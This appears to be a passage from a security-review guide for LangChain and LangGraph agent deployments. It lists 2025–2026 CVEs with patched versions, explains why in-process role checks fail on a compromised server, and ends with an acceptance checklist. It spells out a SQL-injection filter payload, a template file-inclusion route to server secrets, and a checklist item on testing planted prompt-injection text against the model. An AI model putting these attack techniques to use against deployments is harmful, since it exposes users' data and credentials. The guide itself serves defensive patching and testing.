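Even in version 1.0.10, LangGraph still rebuilds unknown types by default and only logs a warning. To block them, a team has to set `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true` and test that saved runs still resume, because strict mode may also block types the application needs. Some checkpointers don't support the automatic list of permitted types and need one written by hand.

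### The LangChain flaws of March 2026 and later ones

*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a report for the data-security company Cyera, describes three flaws. One is the SQL injection that Porat also found. Tokarev exploited it without the second flaw, using a filter key containing `x') OR '1'='1` to make the query return every conversation in the database. Another is the serialization flaw from December 2025, CVE-2025-68664.

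The newly disclosed vulnerability, CVE-2026-34070, is in how LangChain loads prompt templates from configuration files. A template can name another file to include, and LangChain didn't check where that file was. If an application accepted templates from users, a user could name the server's Docker configuration and receive the passwords in it. LangChain fixed this in `langchain-core` 1.2.22.

An application that never loaded templates from outsiders wasn't open to the file-reading attack, and one without the SQLite checkpointer wasn't open to the SQL injection. Tokarev therefore overstates the risk in writing that the flaws offered paths into any company's LangChain deployment.

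According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026), some older functions in `langchain-core` could still build LangChain objects from an attacker's data until versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed this in May. An application is unlikely to be exposed if it turns each user message into plain text before passing it to LangChain. A tester can check this by sending a nested JSON object as the message. In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) reported another way to run code from altered checkpoints, which `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 fixed.

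Taken together, these are the lowest versions that contain the fixes:

| Package | Lowest version | Flaws |
| - | - | - |
| `langchain-core` 1.x | 1.3.3 | CVE-2025-68664, CVE-2026-34070, CVE-2026-44843 |
| `langgraph` | 1.0.10, with strict mode | CVE-2026-28277 |
| `langgraph-checkpoint` | 4.1.1 | CVE-2026-48775 |
| `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` | 3.1.1 | CVE-2025-67644 and the `worker-1` search flaw |
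| `langgraph-checkpoint-postgres` | 3.1.1 | The `worker-1` search flaw |
| `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis` (JavaScript) | 1.0.2 | CVE-2026-27022 |

The checkpointer packages have their own version numbers, so a recent `langchain` doesn't guarantee a recent checkpointer. The reviewer should list the package versions installed on the production server.

### Why role checks don't help on a compromised server

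An attacker who can run code in the agent's process can read the payment key from memory and contact the provider directly, without making a tool call. They can also replace `allowed` with a function that always returns true. According to Check Point, a compromised LangGraph server exposes API keys, past conversations, customer data and access to the internal network, among other things.

Only limits enforced outside that process still hold. With the separate refund service, the attacker can't take the payment key or exceed the service's limits. They can still misuse logged-in workers' tokens, because those tokens pass through the server. A log on another system preserves the records from before the attack, though later ones may be false.

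Check Point also advises putting a proxy that authenticates callers in front of a self-hosted LangGraph server, since LangGraph has no built-in authentication. The proxy blocks unauthenticated callers from outside, but it doesn't check requests that begin inside the server. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Api package* (2026) describes a flaw in which a run's webhook, a request that the server sends out later, could point back at the server's own routes. The server treated that request as internal and didn't authenticate it.

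### Acceptance checklist

| A reviewer should confirm that | Evidence |
| - | - |
| The inventory covers every tool | A passing test that compares it with the names, descriptions and schemas in the running application |
| The code enforces the matrix | Results for all 24 pairs, 14 run and 10 refused, plus a run without the check in which the refusal tests fail |
| Limits hold | Payment records for the boundary amounts and the simultaneous refunds |
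| The model can't choose the user | Results for the missing identity, the other customer's record and the colleague's thread |
| Role changes take effect during a run | A log with one allowed call and one refused call on either side of the change |
| Workers can't approve their own calls | A refused self-approval, and a record that names the real approver |
| The team has tested planted text | The model version, the number of different attacks, the harmful effects in the back end and the best attack found |
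| The log is complete | One day's refunds and emails, matched with the audit records |
| The log contains no secrets | A search for a test password that the tester put into a tool's arguments |
| The packages contain the known fixes | The version list and the strict-mode setting from the production server |
| A compromised agent can't take the payment key | A list of the credentials on the agent's server, without that key |
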